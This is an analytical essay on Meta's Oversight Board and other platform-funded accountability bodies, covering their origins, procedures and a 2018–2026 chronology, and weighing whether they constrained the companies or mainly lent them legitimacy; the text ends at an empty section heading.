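# Meta's Oversight Board and other accountability bodies funded by the platforms they examine

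## Why social media companies began paying for their own oversight

The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts, funded by Meta, that has reviewed some of the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, announced the panel in November 2018. Earlier that year, it had agreed to share data with academics who wanted to study its effects on elections and democracy, through a partnership called Social Science One. The company was under heavy criticism when it invited both groups to examine it. Neither could work without the company, which supplied the Board's funding and the academics' data.

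### Content moderation and the crises of 2016 to 2018

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts on a platform to remove, restrict, label or leave up. In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread online at three-quarters speed, which made her sound drunk. YouTube took it down. Facebook left it up, although it had drawn more than two million views on one Facebook page alone. Kate Klonick, a law professor who had spent months with the Facebook team that designed the Oversight Board, opens her 2020 study, *The Facebook Oversight Board*, with this case. Neither company needed anyone's permission, because US law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment gives the government little power to tell them which lawful speech to carry.

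Each company wrote its own rules. Facebook kept the detailed version of its rules secret until April 2018, when the company published it and expanded its internal appeals process. By then, three scandals had started a public debate about those rules and the company's conduct in general.

Russian operatives had posed as Americans on Facebook around the 2016 presidential election, and the company's account of how many people had seen their posts kept changing. In an April 2018 interview, *Mark Zuckerberg on Facebook’s future, fake news, and Russian mischief*, the journalist Ezra Klein told Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, that the answer had gone from very few people to millions, then perhaps hundreds of millions. Klein saw knowing whether to trust Facebook's disclosures as a bigger problem than a lack of disclosure.

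In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal details of millions of Facebook users without their consent. An academic had gathered the data through a personality-quiz app. Within weeks, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation and Congress had called Zuckerberg to a hearing (Fortune, 2018). Facebook also disclosed that "malicious actors" had probably scraped the public profiles of its two billion users.

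The most serious of the three was Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya minority circulated on Facebook before and during the army's campaign of mass killing and expulsion. In a November 2018 letter, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement*, Zuckerberg conceded that the company had been "too slow". He added that Facebook had proactively identified about 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. These figures don't show how much hate speech stayed up, and nobody outside the company could check them.

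Zuckerberg had meanwhile begun to describe Facebook as "more like a government than a traditional company", because it had to settle disputes over what counted as hate speech and what as legitimate politics. Farrell, Levi and O’Reilly (2018) took up the comparison in *Mark Zuckerberg Runs a Nation-state, and He’s the King* and pointed out how hard it is to check a king's powers. Global Partners Digital (2018), a human rights group, noted that critics accused Facebook of taking down too much, taking down too little and hiding how it decided. No change to the rules could satisfy both the critics who wanted more taken down and those who wanted less, and this gives a company a fairly good reason to want somebody else to make the hardest decisions.

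### The two experiments of 2018

The idea of a separate body came from outside the company. Noah Feldman, a constitutional scholar, pitched it to Facebook in January 2018 and then became an adviser, according to Harvard Law School, where he teaches. In April, Zuckerberg described a version of it in the interview with Klein (Vox, 2018). Facebook staff would make the first decision about a post, and users could then appeal to a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", made up of people who did not work for the company.

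On 15 November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan for an independent body, telling reporters on a call that he no longer believed Facebook should make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety on our own" (Facebook, 2018). The announcement came at an awkward time. The New York Times had reported that week that Facebook's leaders neglected to investigate Russian interference, allegations the company largely denied (Fox Business, *Facebook says it will create independent body to monitor offensive content*).

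Social Science One dealt with a different complaint, Klein's about trusting the numbers. Facebook announced the partnership with two political scientists, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, in April 2018. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, Facebook would supply the data, and the company would have no right to approve findings before publication. Facebook was offering researchers more access at a time when it had particular reason to be nervous about sharing data with them, because the Cambridge Analytica data had leaked through an academic.

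Klonick lists several possible motives for creating the Board, including goodwill, public relations and having someone else to blame for unpopular decisions. Facebook also faced pressure from governments, as the European Union had tightened its privacy law and American politicians were discussing antitrust action. Beneath all of these she finds an economic motive, since Facebook sells advertising and needs users to trust it enough to keep coming back. Her evidence comes from unusual access to the company. She took no money from Facebook and signed no nondisclosure agreement, but says she suspects it let her in partly because a scholarly account would help the Board's standing.

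Legitimacy is the public's belief that it should defer to a decision-maker, whether or not the decisions are good. Football crowds, for example, still accept a referee's authority after a wrong call. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) argues that the Board was designed to win this kind of acceptance for Meta. People also hoped it would resist pressure to delete ever more speech or force the company to explain itself, but in Douek's reading those hopes all served the larger aim of making Meta's power over speech seem less arbitrary. A panel might win Meta public deference without improving its moderation, or improve the moderation a great deal without making anyone think better of the company.

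### How the Board works

The Board's charter, in the version published in February 2023, provides for 11 to 40 members, who may serve up to three three-year terms (Oversight Board, 2023). Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, who then worked with the company to pick 16 more members (Facebook, *Welcoming the Oversight Board*, 2020). The plan was to grow to about 40. By spring 2026, the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* still listed only 20, including a former Danish prime minister, a Nobel Peace laureate, a former editor of The Guardian and a former US federal appeals judge. Meta gave up its part in choosing new members in April 2023, but 15 of those 20 date from the first group, which the company had helped to select. Trustees can remove members for breaching the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case.

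Cases arrive by two routes. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to turn to the Board, whether the user wrote the post or reported it. Meta can also send a case or policy question itself, which is a referral; the cases are supposed to be both significant and difficult. The Board is free to refuse either kind. In its bylaws of June 2025 the Oversight Board (2025) set out what happens next:

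1. A committee of members picks cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days of the appeal or referral.
2. Staff assign each standard case to five members, at random as far as availability allows, with at least one from the region that the post mainly affects.
3. The panel reads statements from the user and from Meta, asks for more information if it wants it, and deliberates in private. Nobody may abstain.
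4. The whole Board sees the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.
5. The Board publishes the ruling, ideally within 90 days of announcing the case.

Urgent cases can go through an expedited review of at most 30 days. The Board uses a shorter "summary" procedure when Meta admits its mistake after the Board asks about the post.

The Board's review of a case produces a decision and recommendations. The decision settles whether the particular post stays up or comes down. Meta has promised to carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law, and to look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way where it judges that feasible. Recommendations concern Meta's rules or systems. Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days (originally 30, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*) but need not follow them.

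Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its recommendations. In one case, Meta's reviewers had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, so software deleted every new copy. The Board ruled that the cartoon broke no rule, and Meta had to comply. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how the Board also recommended that Meta remove such mistakes from the bank faster. This recommendation affected far more posts than the ruling did.

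Even the Board's binding decisions have no statute behind them, and Douek describes them as having force only for as long as Meta agrees that they do.

### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

- April 2018: Zuckerberg floats the "Supreme Court" idea, and Facebook announces the academic data partnership.
- November 2018: Zuckerberg commits the company to building an independent appeal body.
- January 2019: Facebook releases a draft charter for public comment, with an introduction by its head of global affairs, Clegg (2019), in *Charting a Course for an Oversight Board for Content Decisions*.
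- September 2019: Facebook publishes the final charter.
- December 2019: Facebook announces the trust that it set up in October to pay for the Board, along with an initial commitment of $130 million, which Harris, in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, expected to last about six years.
- May 2020: Facebook names the first 20 members.
- October 2020: The Board starts taking appeals, at first only from users whose posts Facebook had removed.
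- January 2021: The Board publishes its first five decisions and overturns Facebook in four, according to the timeline in the Oversight Board's *How we do our work*.
- April 2021: Users gain the right to appeal against posts that Facebook has left up.
- May 2021: The Board upholds the suspension of Donald Trump but criticizes Facebook for making it indefinite.
- February 2023: Charter and bylaw changes introduce expedited and summary decisions.
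- February 2024: The Board's scope expands to Threads, Meta's text-based network.
- April 2026: Unnamed sources tell Platformer that Meta has cut the Board's funding and may end it after 2028 (Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* also mentions a slowdown in referrals).
- May 2026: Meta adds $13 million, enough to keep the Board running through 2028, Reuters reports.
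- June 2026: The Board issues its first ruling on permanent account bans, which MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) summarizes.
- October 2026: In a statement from the Oversight Board (2026), the co-chairs criticize Meta for removing a "No Kings" protest account before the US midterm elections and for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

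### Four things a watchdog may or may not control

An oversight body like this can be independent of a company in one respect and entirely dependent on it in another. Klonick looks for three kinds of independence in the Board: jurisdictional, intellectual and financial. Four practical questions are more useful for comparing the Board with other arrangements.

The first question about such a body is who pays for it and whether they can stop. Meta cannot take back what it has given to the Board's trust, but it has no duty to give more. The second is what the body may examine. The Board can rule on a Facebook post, for instance, but not on a WhatsApp message. The third is whether the body can get the evidence it needs, since the company may hold all the evidence and withhold it. Under the bylaws, Meta may decline a Board request for information if Meta considers it not reasonably required for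 the decision. The last is what a finding leads to, which can range from an enforceable order to a simple acknowledgment.

An oversight body's strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Social Science One had funders other than Facebook, but its researchers could study only what Facebook gave them. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which can still order the company to restore a post.

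Other platforms created advisory councils with less power than either. Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 from outside groups working on issues such as online harassment, child safety and suicide prevention. Members advised on products and rules but had no endowment, no right to company data and no say over individual posts. Twitter dissolved the council by email in December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company, on a day when members were due to meet company representatives.

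## The case that funded bodies constrained the companies

Noah Feldman's argument for a panel above Facebook works even if the company's executives mean well. Almost everyone supports free speech in general, he said in PBS's *Noah Feldman on a “Supreme Court” for Facebook* (2019), but people who hate a particular post press Facebook to delete it, and a profit-making company tends to listen to them. If this happens often enough, the platform ends up with much less free speech than most of its users wanted, although nobody chose that outcome. Governments face a similar temptation, and many countries guard against it with a constitutional court that the politics of the moment can't sway. Feldman proposed the same remedy for Facebook, which would limit its own power to give in before the next angry campaign began.

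### Feldman's memos to Facebook

Feldman wrote his first memo to the company on 30 January 2018. Klonick, who has a copy, describes it as a short document on the virtues a "Facebook Supreme Court" would need and how it might solve problems for both the company and its users. Feldman's close friend Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, passed the memo to Zuckerberg. Facebook was already working on the concept, and advocacy groups were pressing for outside review of removals, so the memo may have done more to shape the plan than to start it.

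In a passage that appears in NextDraft's *Social Order*, Feldman proposed that social media companies create "quasi-legal systems" for hard questions about speech. These tribunals could cite judges from different countries, and he thought real courts would eventually cite the tribunals. He responded to unease about a corporate court by pointing out that national legal systems grew out of private courts run by notables or religious authorities. That precedent supports starting privately better than it supports staying private, since states mostly took those courts over.

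Feldman also wrote two white papers that year, which Facebook (2019) summarized in the report on its public consultation. He wanted the new body to sit above the existing appeals process, where it could refine the arguments in difficult cases and leave routine ones to others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his plan for a top tier of people with national or international reputations, some of them perhaps retired constitutional judges, who would bring the court at least as much prestige as they took from it. It is more awkward for a company to ignore a famous judge whom it has publicly asked for a ruling than an unknown consultant, and the judge doesn't need the company's approval to have a career. Cato complained that Feldman relied too heavily on lawyers, who would not represent the users living under their rulings.

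### A public promise and the price of breaking it

Since no law makes Meta obey the Board, defenders need some other reason for it to do so, and the one they have is embarrassment. It works roughly like this:

1. Meta promises in public, through the charter, to carry out every lawful ruling on a post.
2. The Board publishes each ruling with its reasons, so anyone can see what Meta has to do.
3. If Meta refuses, nobody needs to argue about what counts as a breach. The post is either back up or it isn't.
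4. Journalists, legislators and users then have a simple story about a company that broke its word, and Meta loses some of the trust that its advertising business depends on.

Klonick gives the best grounds for believing that Meta has reason to comply with the Board. Before the Board existed, users could influence Facebook only through haphazard collective complaint, which worked because disappointed users threaten its revenue. By publishing its work, the Board can direct that pressure at a specific decision. Meta also has a financial reason to comply, because openly defying the Board even once would waste much of the money it has spent on it.

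According to the Oversight Board, Meta had kept its promise to honor the Board's rulings as of December 2025. This is a good record, but it was easy to keep, since restoring a cartoon to Facebook places almost no burden on Meta. It is therefore weak evidence of how Meta would treat a ruling it strongly opposed.

The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on who is watching. According to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (December 2025), most Facebook and Instagram users probably have little or no idea that the Board exists. Klonick told the newsletter that tech companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators in 2020, partly "because they couldn't buy the White House". A company that no longer fears regulators has less to lose by breaking a promise it made partly to reassure them.

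### Reasons on the record

Defenders think Meta's duty to answer recommendations is more useful than it looks. Executives can reject private advice without explaining why, but when they must reply in writing, they need a reason that will hold up under hostile scrutiny. Critics can quote that reason later if it turns out to be false.

The Board also questions Meta while it works on a case and can publish what it learns. In 2024, for example, it published Meta's disclosure that "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", led to more removals under the company's content rules than any other single word. Meta had been treating the word as praise for terrorism whenever it appeared near the name of a person on the company's list of dangerous individuals, though people use it in many other ways. Users whose posts were removed had no way to discover that their cases were part of such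 a large pattern.

The Board claims that even advice Meta rejects does some good. It says publicity makes a problem better known, civil society groups take it up with the company, and Meta sometimes acts eventually. This is plausible but very hard to test. If Meta changes a rule two years after refusing to, the Board's advice is only one of several possible causes.

Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations, but it doesn't have to disclose the data they call for. After Meta wrongly removed posts from opposing sides of the American abortion debate, the Board asked it to regularly publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violence. Meta had not provided the data by December 2025, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether the mistakes were isolated, although they did know what data to ask for.

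### Allies inside the company and a way in from outside

People inside a large company disagree about its rules. Someone on the policy staff may have argued for months that a rule is too harsh and lost to a more powerful team. A recommendation from the Board gives that employee a reason to raise the issue again, because outside experts now agree and Meta has to reply by a deadline.

This part of the case has the least evidence, and most of it is indirect. Klonick found that the team building the Board reported to Clegg, who reported to Zuckerberg, and she took the short chain of command as a sign of major commitment. That shows the project had powerful sponsors at the start, but not that the Board's advice later helped anyone win an argument. An ally also helps only employees who still have a say, and Platformer reports that in 2025 Meta abruptly sidelined its policy team and let lobbyists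 rewrite its content rules.

There is better evidence that groups outside the company gained from the Board. For most of Facebook's history, Klonick writes, people got a post restored through a contact, such as an employee, a well-connected advocacy group or a journalist. Facebook had removed "The Terror of War", the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, thousands of times before September 2016, when it censored a user with enough influence to attract press coverage. Even governments and organized campaigners had trouble getting heard, and Klonick described the process to Platformer as "real black magic". She considers the open channel that replaced it the Board's one huge benefit.

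The channel consists largely of public comments, which anyone can submit on a pending case. *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology and R Street, a conservative think tank, submitted arguments while the Board was considering Donald Trump's suspension, much as outside groups file briefs with a court. By December 2025 the Board had received more than 11,000 comments. Klonick also thought that campaigners who objected to a rule could organize many appeals against the same kind of removal to improve their odds of being heard, and then challenge both the rule and the removal.

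Individual users are much less likely to have the Board hear their case. Klonick calculated that in mid-2019, about 170,000 pieces of content a day stayed down after an appeal to Facebook. If users had taken 1% of these to the Board, it would have received about 1,700 cases a day.

### From court to lever

Numbers like these make it hard to defend the Board as a court, and Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor and one of its co-chairs, doesn't defend it that way. He told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much by themselves. He thinks a case matters when the Board uses it to examine a wider problem, as it did when one deleted cartoon led it to Meta's bank of forbidden images. Carozza never liked the comparison with a court and thinks it held the Board back. Courts wait for a case and then rule narrowly, so the Board kept quiet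 about problems at Meta that no case had raised.

Feldman wanted an institution that the company had to obey. Carozza's version is more realistic but weaker, because in it the binding rulings serve mainly to draw attention to advice that Meta can decline.

He sees the most value in the global South, where the Board takes up cases that American newspapers would probably never cover. The co-chairs say 95% of Facebook's users are outside the United States, a figure that Aswad, Carozza and colleagues use in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* to argue that every platform needs outside review. Platformer raises the possibility that the Board does the most good in regions where Meta's leaders care least. If so, users there do benefit, but that is little evidence of whether the Board can stop Meta from doing something it badly wants to do.

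Some academics outside the Board share its co-chairs' high opinion of it. Ang and Haristya (2024), in *The Governance, Legitimacy and Efficacy of Facebook's Oversight Board*, counted more than 100 decisions and found that the Board had overturned Meta in 80% of them. They concluded that Meta could not handle such decisions well by itself and that other companies could copy the structure. The Board picks a few difficult or suspicious cases out of an enormous number, so the 80% isn't Meta's overall error rate.

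### The parallel case for data partnerships

Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, who founded Social Science One, wanted knowledge from Facebook rather than the rulings Feldman wanted. They argue in *A New Model for Industry-Academic Partnerships* (2019) that companies hold data that could greatly help social science, but that privacy, trade secrets and political sensitivities often keep scholars out. They propose dividing the work between two groups of academics. A commission of respected academics gets access to all the company's relevant information and systems and decides which areas are open for study, and other academics then do the research, free of any company veto (IQSS, *Gary King instrumental in developing new model for academic collaboration with industry*). This lets the company entrust its secrets to a few people instead of everyone who wants to publish.

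Another argument for cooperation is that some experiments require it. To find out whether a news feed changes people's opinions, researchers would ideally give a random group of users a different feed and compare them with everyone else. Outsiders can run surveys, collect public posts, or use a browser extension to rearrange what volunteers see, but only the company can change the ranking inside its own app for a large random sample of users. Academics who refuse to work with it therefore give up some of the best evidence about how the platform affects people, which its critics need as much as anyone.

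A study can make it harder for Facebook to maintain a false public claim, even though it can't order the company to do anything. This only works if the company has supplied accurate data and cannot suppress the result.

### Compared with what?

The Board is plainly inadequate as a regulator, but its defenders reply that nobody was offering Facebook's users a good one in 2018. At the time, executives made decisions that no outsider reviewed, a system that Klonick calls "unchecked". The law professor Anupam Chander adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to make the point, calling a Facebook Supreme Court the worst idea, except for all the others (Chander (2019), in *A Facebook Supreme Court?*).

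Klonick adds that governments shouldn't control speech either. In the United States, given the First Amendment, abolishing the Board would return its decisions to Mark Zuckerberg. Even a perfect regulator would struggle with disputes that have no agreed answer, which is one reason Douek and Klonick wrote in Lawfare in June 2019 that people needed a forum to work through them in public.

When Platformer asked Klonick to grade the Board in December 2025, she reluctantly gave it a C. Its decisions were more thoughtful and rigorous than she had expected, but the project as a whole had disappointed her, and she suspected that its funding made members less willing to push back. She would still have gone ahead with the project. Almost everyone Platformer spoke to similarly complained about the Board but said it was better than the alternative.

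This defense depends on what would have happened without the Board. If executives would have kept deciding alone, even a weak check is an improvement. But if the Board helped Facebook delay legislation, it should be compared with the law that might have passed, especially in Europe, where legislators have more freedom to regulate speech.

### What the evidence would have to show

These bodies constrained the companies only if they got them to act against their wishes, so the number of rulings that Meta obeyed is weak evidence. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which Meta lost money, political favor or control over its own rules by complying. A recommendation counts if Meta would not have made the change anyway, and it counts for more if the change affected posts that the Board never saw. For the data partnerships to count, academics must have been able to study questions that the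 company would rather have avoided, using data that they could check.

In the years after 2018, Facebook was widely criticized and had reasons to behave well with or without a Board, so this period is a fairly easy test of the Board's influence. A harder test came in January 2025, when Meta announced, without warning the Board, that it would permit new categories of hate speech. Platformer attributes the change to Meta's wish to impress the Trump administration. If the Board had any influence over Meta by then, what happened to those rules afterwards should show it.

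## The case that they mainly lent legitimacy

After Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025 without warning the Board, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, urged the whole Board to resign. The coalition wrote in an open letter that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" (covered in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*). American campaigners had asked Board members to quit as early as July 2020, three months before the Board took its first appeal. In their view, members who stayed did harm by making the company look accountable while changing very little.

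Critics who worry that the Board mainly lent Facebook legitimacy disagree about how independent and powerful it is. Early critics called it a sham, a powerless panel that Facebook had built for show. Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, thinks the Board is independent and has won reforms, but that it gained respect without doing the hardest part of its job. Proof of the Board's independence would therefore refute the sham charge but not Douek's argument.

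### The sham charge

In May 2020, days after Facebook named the Board's first members, the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan wrote in Wired about the "folly" of self-regulation. A year later, Jessica González, co-chief executive of the media campaign group Free Press, and Carmen Scurato called the Board "dysfunctional by design" in the same magazine. By then the critics had a rival body, the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Its founders brought together academics, lawyers, journalists and civil rights campaigners in 2020 to press for outside regulation of the company, according to The Citizens' *The Real Facebook Oversight Board*.

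Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, and Maria Ressa, co-founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, made this charge at length in Time in January 2021, soon after Facebook asked the Board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension. Both were founding members of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of Facebook's critics. They called Meta's Board a "McGuffin", a film term for an object that everyone chases but that has no importance of its own.

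The critics objected first to the Board's remit. It could take only a handful of cases, always late, while millions of harmful posts circulated. It ruled on individual posts, whereas McNamee and Ressa blamed Facebook's business model, which profits from harmful material because people engage with it. The Daily Beast's *Facebook’s Toothless, Authoritarian ‘Oversight Board’ Is Downright Trumpy* likened the members to corporate consultants posing as a court, with no power to make Facebook change its business model.

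In July 2020, Accountable Tech, Free Press, the Sierra Club and others wrote to the five American members, asking them to demand real authority or step down. *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (Accountable Tech, 2020) includes the letter, which focused on the members' reputations and didn't question their good faith. "Your venerable records and integrity are precisely what Facebook recognized as valuable," the campaigners wrote. Feldman had wanted eminent members for their prestige, and the campaigners expected Facebook to gain that prestige. Few members took the campaigners' advice, and most of the first group were still serving in spring 2026.

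The most serious claim was that the Board weakened pressure for legislation. McNamee and Ressa wanted personal liability for executives and engineers who cause harm, tighter limits on the use of personal data, and the breakup of tech monopolies, and they feared that the Board would distract people from these goals. Accountable Tech's *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020) points to a February 2020 op-ed in which Zuckerberg, while ostensibly calling for more regulation, promoted a Board that had no members yet. Platformer likewise reports that he once saw it as protection against onerous rules. This is decent evidence of what Zuckerberg hoped for, but it doesn't show that any legislator held back, and the European Union passed the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on large platforms, in 2022.

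Some of these critics' predictions were wrong. McNamee and Ressa thought the Board would probably consider only the First Amendment and so recommend reinstating Trump, which they believed Facebook wanted. In May 2021 the Board upheld the suspension. It had also adopted international human rights law as its main standard, and later that month it overturned Facebook in a Russian case because the company's rule did not meet that standard. A panel that existed only to approve Facebook's rules would probably not have overturned the company on those grounds.

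González welcomed the Trump ruling but called it a "temporary Band-Aid", and said that nobody could trust the Board to rule independently in future because it belonged to "the same toxic apparatus" (Free Press, *Oversight Board's Trump Decision Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2021). This makes the charge very hard to refute, because no ruling could have counted in the Board's favor if reinstating Trump would have proved that it served Facebook and keeping him off proved nothing.

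The critics also used "legitimacy" in two ways. One campaigner whose reaction Tech Policy Press published said the Board had "no legitimacy to make real decisions". Nicole Gill, who ran Accountable Tech, said Facebook had designed it "to lend an air of legitimacy" to toxic policies. The two statements are compatible if the Board doesn't deserve the public's trust but gets it anyway. But in 2020 and 2021 the Board drew a good deal of ridicule. The charge holds only if the public was far more impressed than the people writing about the Board, and the critics offered no evidence that it was.

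### What Douek concedes

Douek examined the Board's decisions up to June 2023 and rejected the word "sham". In one of the first cases, about a post on breast cancer symptoms, Facebook admitted its mistake, restored the post and argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway. If it had not, the company could have avoided questions and recommendations whenever it wanted by reversing its decision on a post.

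The Board also made broader recommendations than Meta had planned for, and Meta said some of them needed years of investment. At the Board's prompting, Meta hired an outside firm to review its moderation in Israel and Palestine, and promised to tell users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. Campaigners had pursued both issues for years without success.

### How a body can win respect without results

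Douek's own argument starts from the lack of agreement about what good moderation would achieve. Feldman wanted a counterweight to censorship. By that measure the Board was doing well, because it put a post back up in all but three of the cases where it changed the outcome. Someone who thinks Meta leaves up too much hate speech would call the same record a failure. It was also unclear whom the Board served. Zuckerberg said it would focus on Facebook's "community", but a post can endanger people who have never opened an account.

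People who disagree about results can still agree on what a fair procedure looks like. The Board invites comments, hears from both sides and publishes its reasons in a format familiar to lawyers. This helped it gain considerable acceptance despite having no legal standing. Israel's Supreme Court has mentioned the Board as an example of the due process Meta offers. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis carry its decisions alongside official materials, and London's Metropolitan Police has submitted comments to it.

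This is good evidence about lawyers, officials and academics, but much weaker evidence about the public, most of whom have probably never heard of the Board.

Meta can stop listening to the Board whenever it likes, so the Board needs enough public approval to make ignoring it embarrassing. It loses that approval if it goes easy on Meta and looks fake, but if it pushes too hard, Meta may ignore it and make it look weak. One member said openly that "we can't be too tough, lest this experiment kind of fail on inception". The safest course is to criticize Meta's procedures, which looks stern and doesn't commit the Board to an answer that many people will hate.

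Douek finds this pattern in the Board's most contentious work:

- In July 2022, Meta asked whether it should go on removing false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later, the Board told it to keep the policy for the time being and to reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing, with wider consultation. Meta had more or less asked the Board to do that job.
- In a case about nudity and gender identity, the Board told Meta to write "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" for adult nudity, but did not propose any.
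- In the Trump case, it left Facebook to decide how long the suspension should last.

The COVID example is weaker than it looks, because judges and human rights lawyers have no special skill in assessing 80 medical claims, and the Board may have been sensible to send Meta to people who do. The nudity case is more damaging because it was mainly about a conflict of values, which is what a Board of this kind exists to weigh. The Board can also avoid trouble by deciding very few cases. It issued 45 decisions in its first three years, fewer than the 60 full opinions that the nine justices of the US Supreme Court issued in the 2021 term.

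Douek also complains that the Board's reasons are thin. Human rights law mostly restrains governments, which can imprison people. Meta can't, but it can do things that no human rights court has considered, such as putting a warning screen over a photograph. So somebody has to work out which limits on governments should also bind a company, and why. In an early decision the Board called clarifying this its "principal task", but Douek thinks it never seriously tried.

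In 2021, for instance, the Board let Facebook ban blackface, including portrayals of the Dutch character Zwarte Piet, while accepting that human rights law would forbid a government to impose such a ban. A majority cited the harm that such images cause but did not explain why a company may go further than a state. The rulings on warning screens are harder still to follow:

1. In June 2022 the Board approved a screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan, because viewers could still choose to watch.
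2. In November 2022 it rejected one over a photograph of what looked like a dead body in Ukraine, as an unnecessary restriction on expression.
3. In June 2023 it approved one over a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties.

The images may have differed in how graphic they were, as the Board briefly suggested in the last case, but a moderator judging a fourth image would still have little guidance. Good Authority, a political science site, had made a similar point in May 2021, when it called the Board's principles unobjectionable but unable to settle the cases before it. Not all specialists have such a low opinion of the decisions, and Klonick thinks better of them.

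### Courts under authoritarian rulers

Douek compares the Board to a court in a dictatorship. The comparison rests on research into why rulers who could manage without independent judges keep them. One reason is that rulers need less force when people accept their rule, as Ginsburg and Moustafa explain in *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics*. When Ferdinand Marcos imposed martial law in the Philippines in 1972, he cracked down on his opponents but left the courts open, and assured the public that the Supreme Court would enforce checks and balances.

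Such courts help a ruler only if they sometimes rule against him. If everyone can see that the judges take orders, the law will "mask nothing, legitimize nothing", as the historian E. P. Thompson put it. A ruler can solve this by leaving judges fairly free but restricting what they may hear, as the postwar governments of South Korea and Taiwan did. In Douek's account, Meta did something similar by giving the Board strong protection from interference while keeping it away from advertising and the systems that determine which posts spread.

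The political scientist Martin Shapiro pointed out that judges in this position lose their standing if they challenge the regime so boldly that it ignores them, and also if they never challenge it. If they get the balance right, they keep their standing, and some of it passes to the regime because they are part of it. Useful courts lend legitimacy in this way as much as useless ones do. That the Board lends Meta some legitimacy is therefore not much of an objection by itself. The strength of the objection depends on what Meta had to give up in return.

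In one respect, the comparison fits even better than Douek's main use of it suggests, because appeals show rulers what their own officials are doing, which they otherwise struggle to find out. *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes* (Moustafa 2014) reports that citizens win, in whole or in part, about 40% of the cases they bring against local officials in China's administrative courts. Many of these losses by local officials help the central government discipline distant subordinates. Meta's huge moderation operation also misapplies its rules. In 2022, the company decided that it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted. The Board can therefore overturn Meta's decisions very often without Meta's leaders minding.

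But courts of this kind don't always stay within the limits set for them. Egypt's rulers gave their Supreme Constitutional Court unusual autonomy to reassure investors that their property was safe. Within a decade, Moustafa writes, the court was often ruling against the regime and widening political rights. Singapore's government, by contrast, has used law and courts to promote growth while keeping firm political control. Because there are precedents for both outcomes, the comparison can't show whether the Board would exceed its limits.

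The comparison with a dictator's court also leaves out the democracies where Meta operates. The Board has more freedom than judges under Marcos had, because Meta can't jail anyone, its users can leave, and a free press reports what the Board says. Elected legislatures could also pass laws to govern Meta directly. Early critics feared most that the Board would discourage them from doing so. The comparison can't show whether it did, because a dictatorship has no independent legislature to discourage.

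### Is acceptance worth having?

Defenders can accept most of this and reply that a body needs respect before powerful people will listen to it. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Michael McConnell, a former federal judge and one of the Board's co-chairs, as saying that Facebook "exercises too much power" and that the Board had to bring some discipline to it. The Board cannot do that without standing of its own. Young courts often avoid fights they would lose. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court avoided a clash with the president by ruling that it had no jurisdiction, and in the same judgment it established its power to strike down laws.

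Douek grants that the Board needs public approval and that avoiding controversy may have helped it survive. But building support makes sense only if the Board eventually uses that support, and Meta has little reason to send hard questions to a board that keeps sending them back. Public approval is also a poor measure of success, because the Board won it while neglecting central parts of its work. Observers were relieved that somebody was supervising Meta and didn't look closely at what the supervision achieved. Douek sees the same faith in procedure in the DSA and in Texas and Florida laws, which require platforms to give users notices, reasons and appeals.

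The events of 2025 partly support Douek's explanation. The Board had by then spent more than four years building its reputation. When Meta announced its new rules, the Board welcomed the company's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking, in a statement that Platformer calls "bizarrely upbeat". Later that year it emerged that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that the company had projected $16 billion in 2024 revenue from scams and ads for banned goods. By December, the Board had not responded to either. Carozza instead blames the Board's habit of acting like a court, and Klonick blames its members' paychecks. The silence also didn't last, since the co-chairs publicly criticized Meta in October 2026.

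Neither kind of critic establishes that the Board's reputation did much for Meta. Douek notes that Meta seemed to receive no less criticism than Twitter and YouTube for letting Trump back, although only Meta had put the matter through a long public review. The Board also did not persuade lawmakers that they could leave Meta alone. It clearly earned some respect for itself, but there is little evidence that this respect extended to the company.

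### What each version predicts

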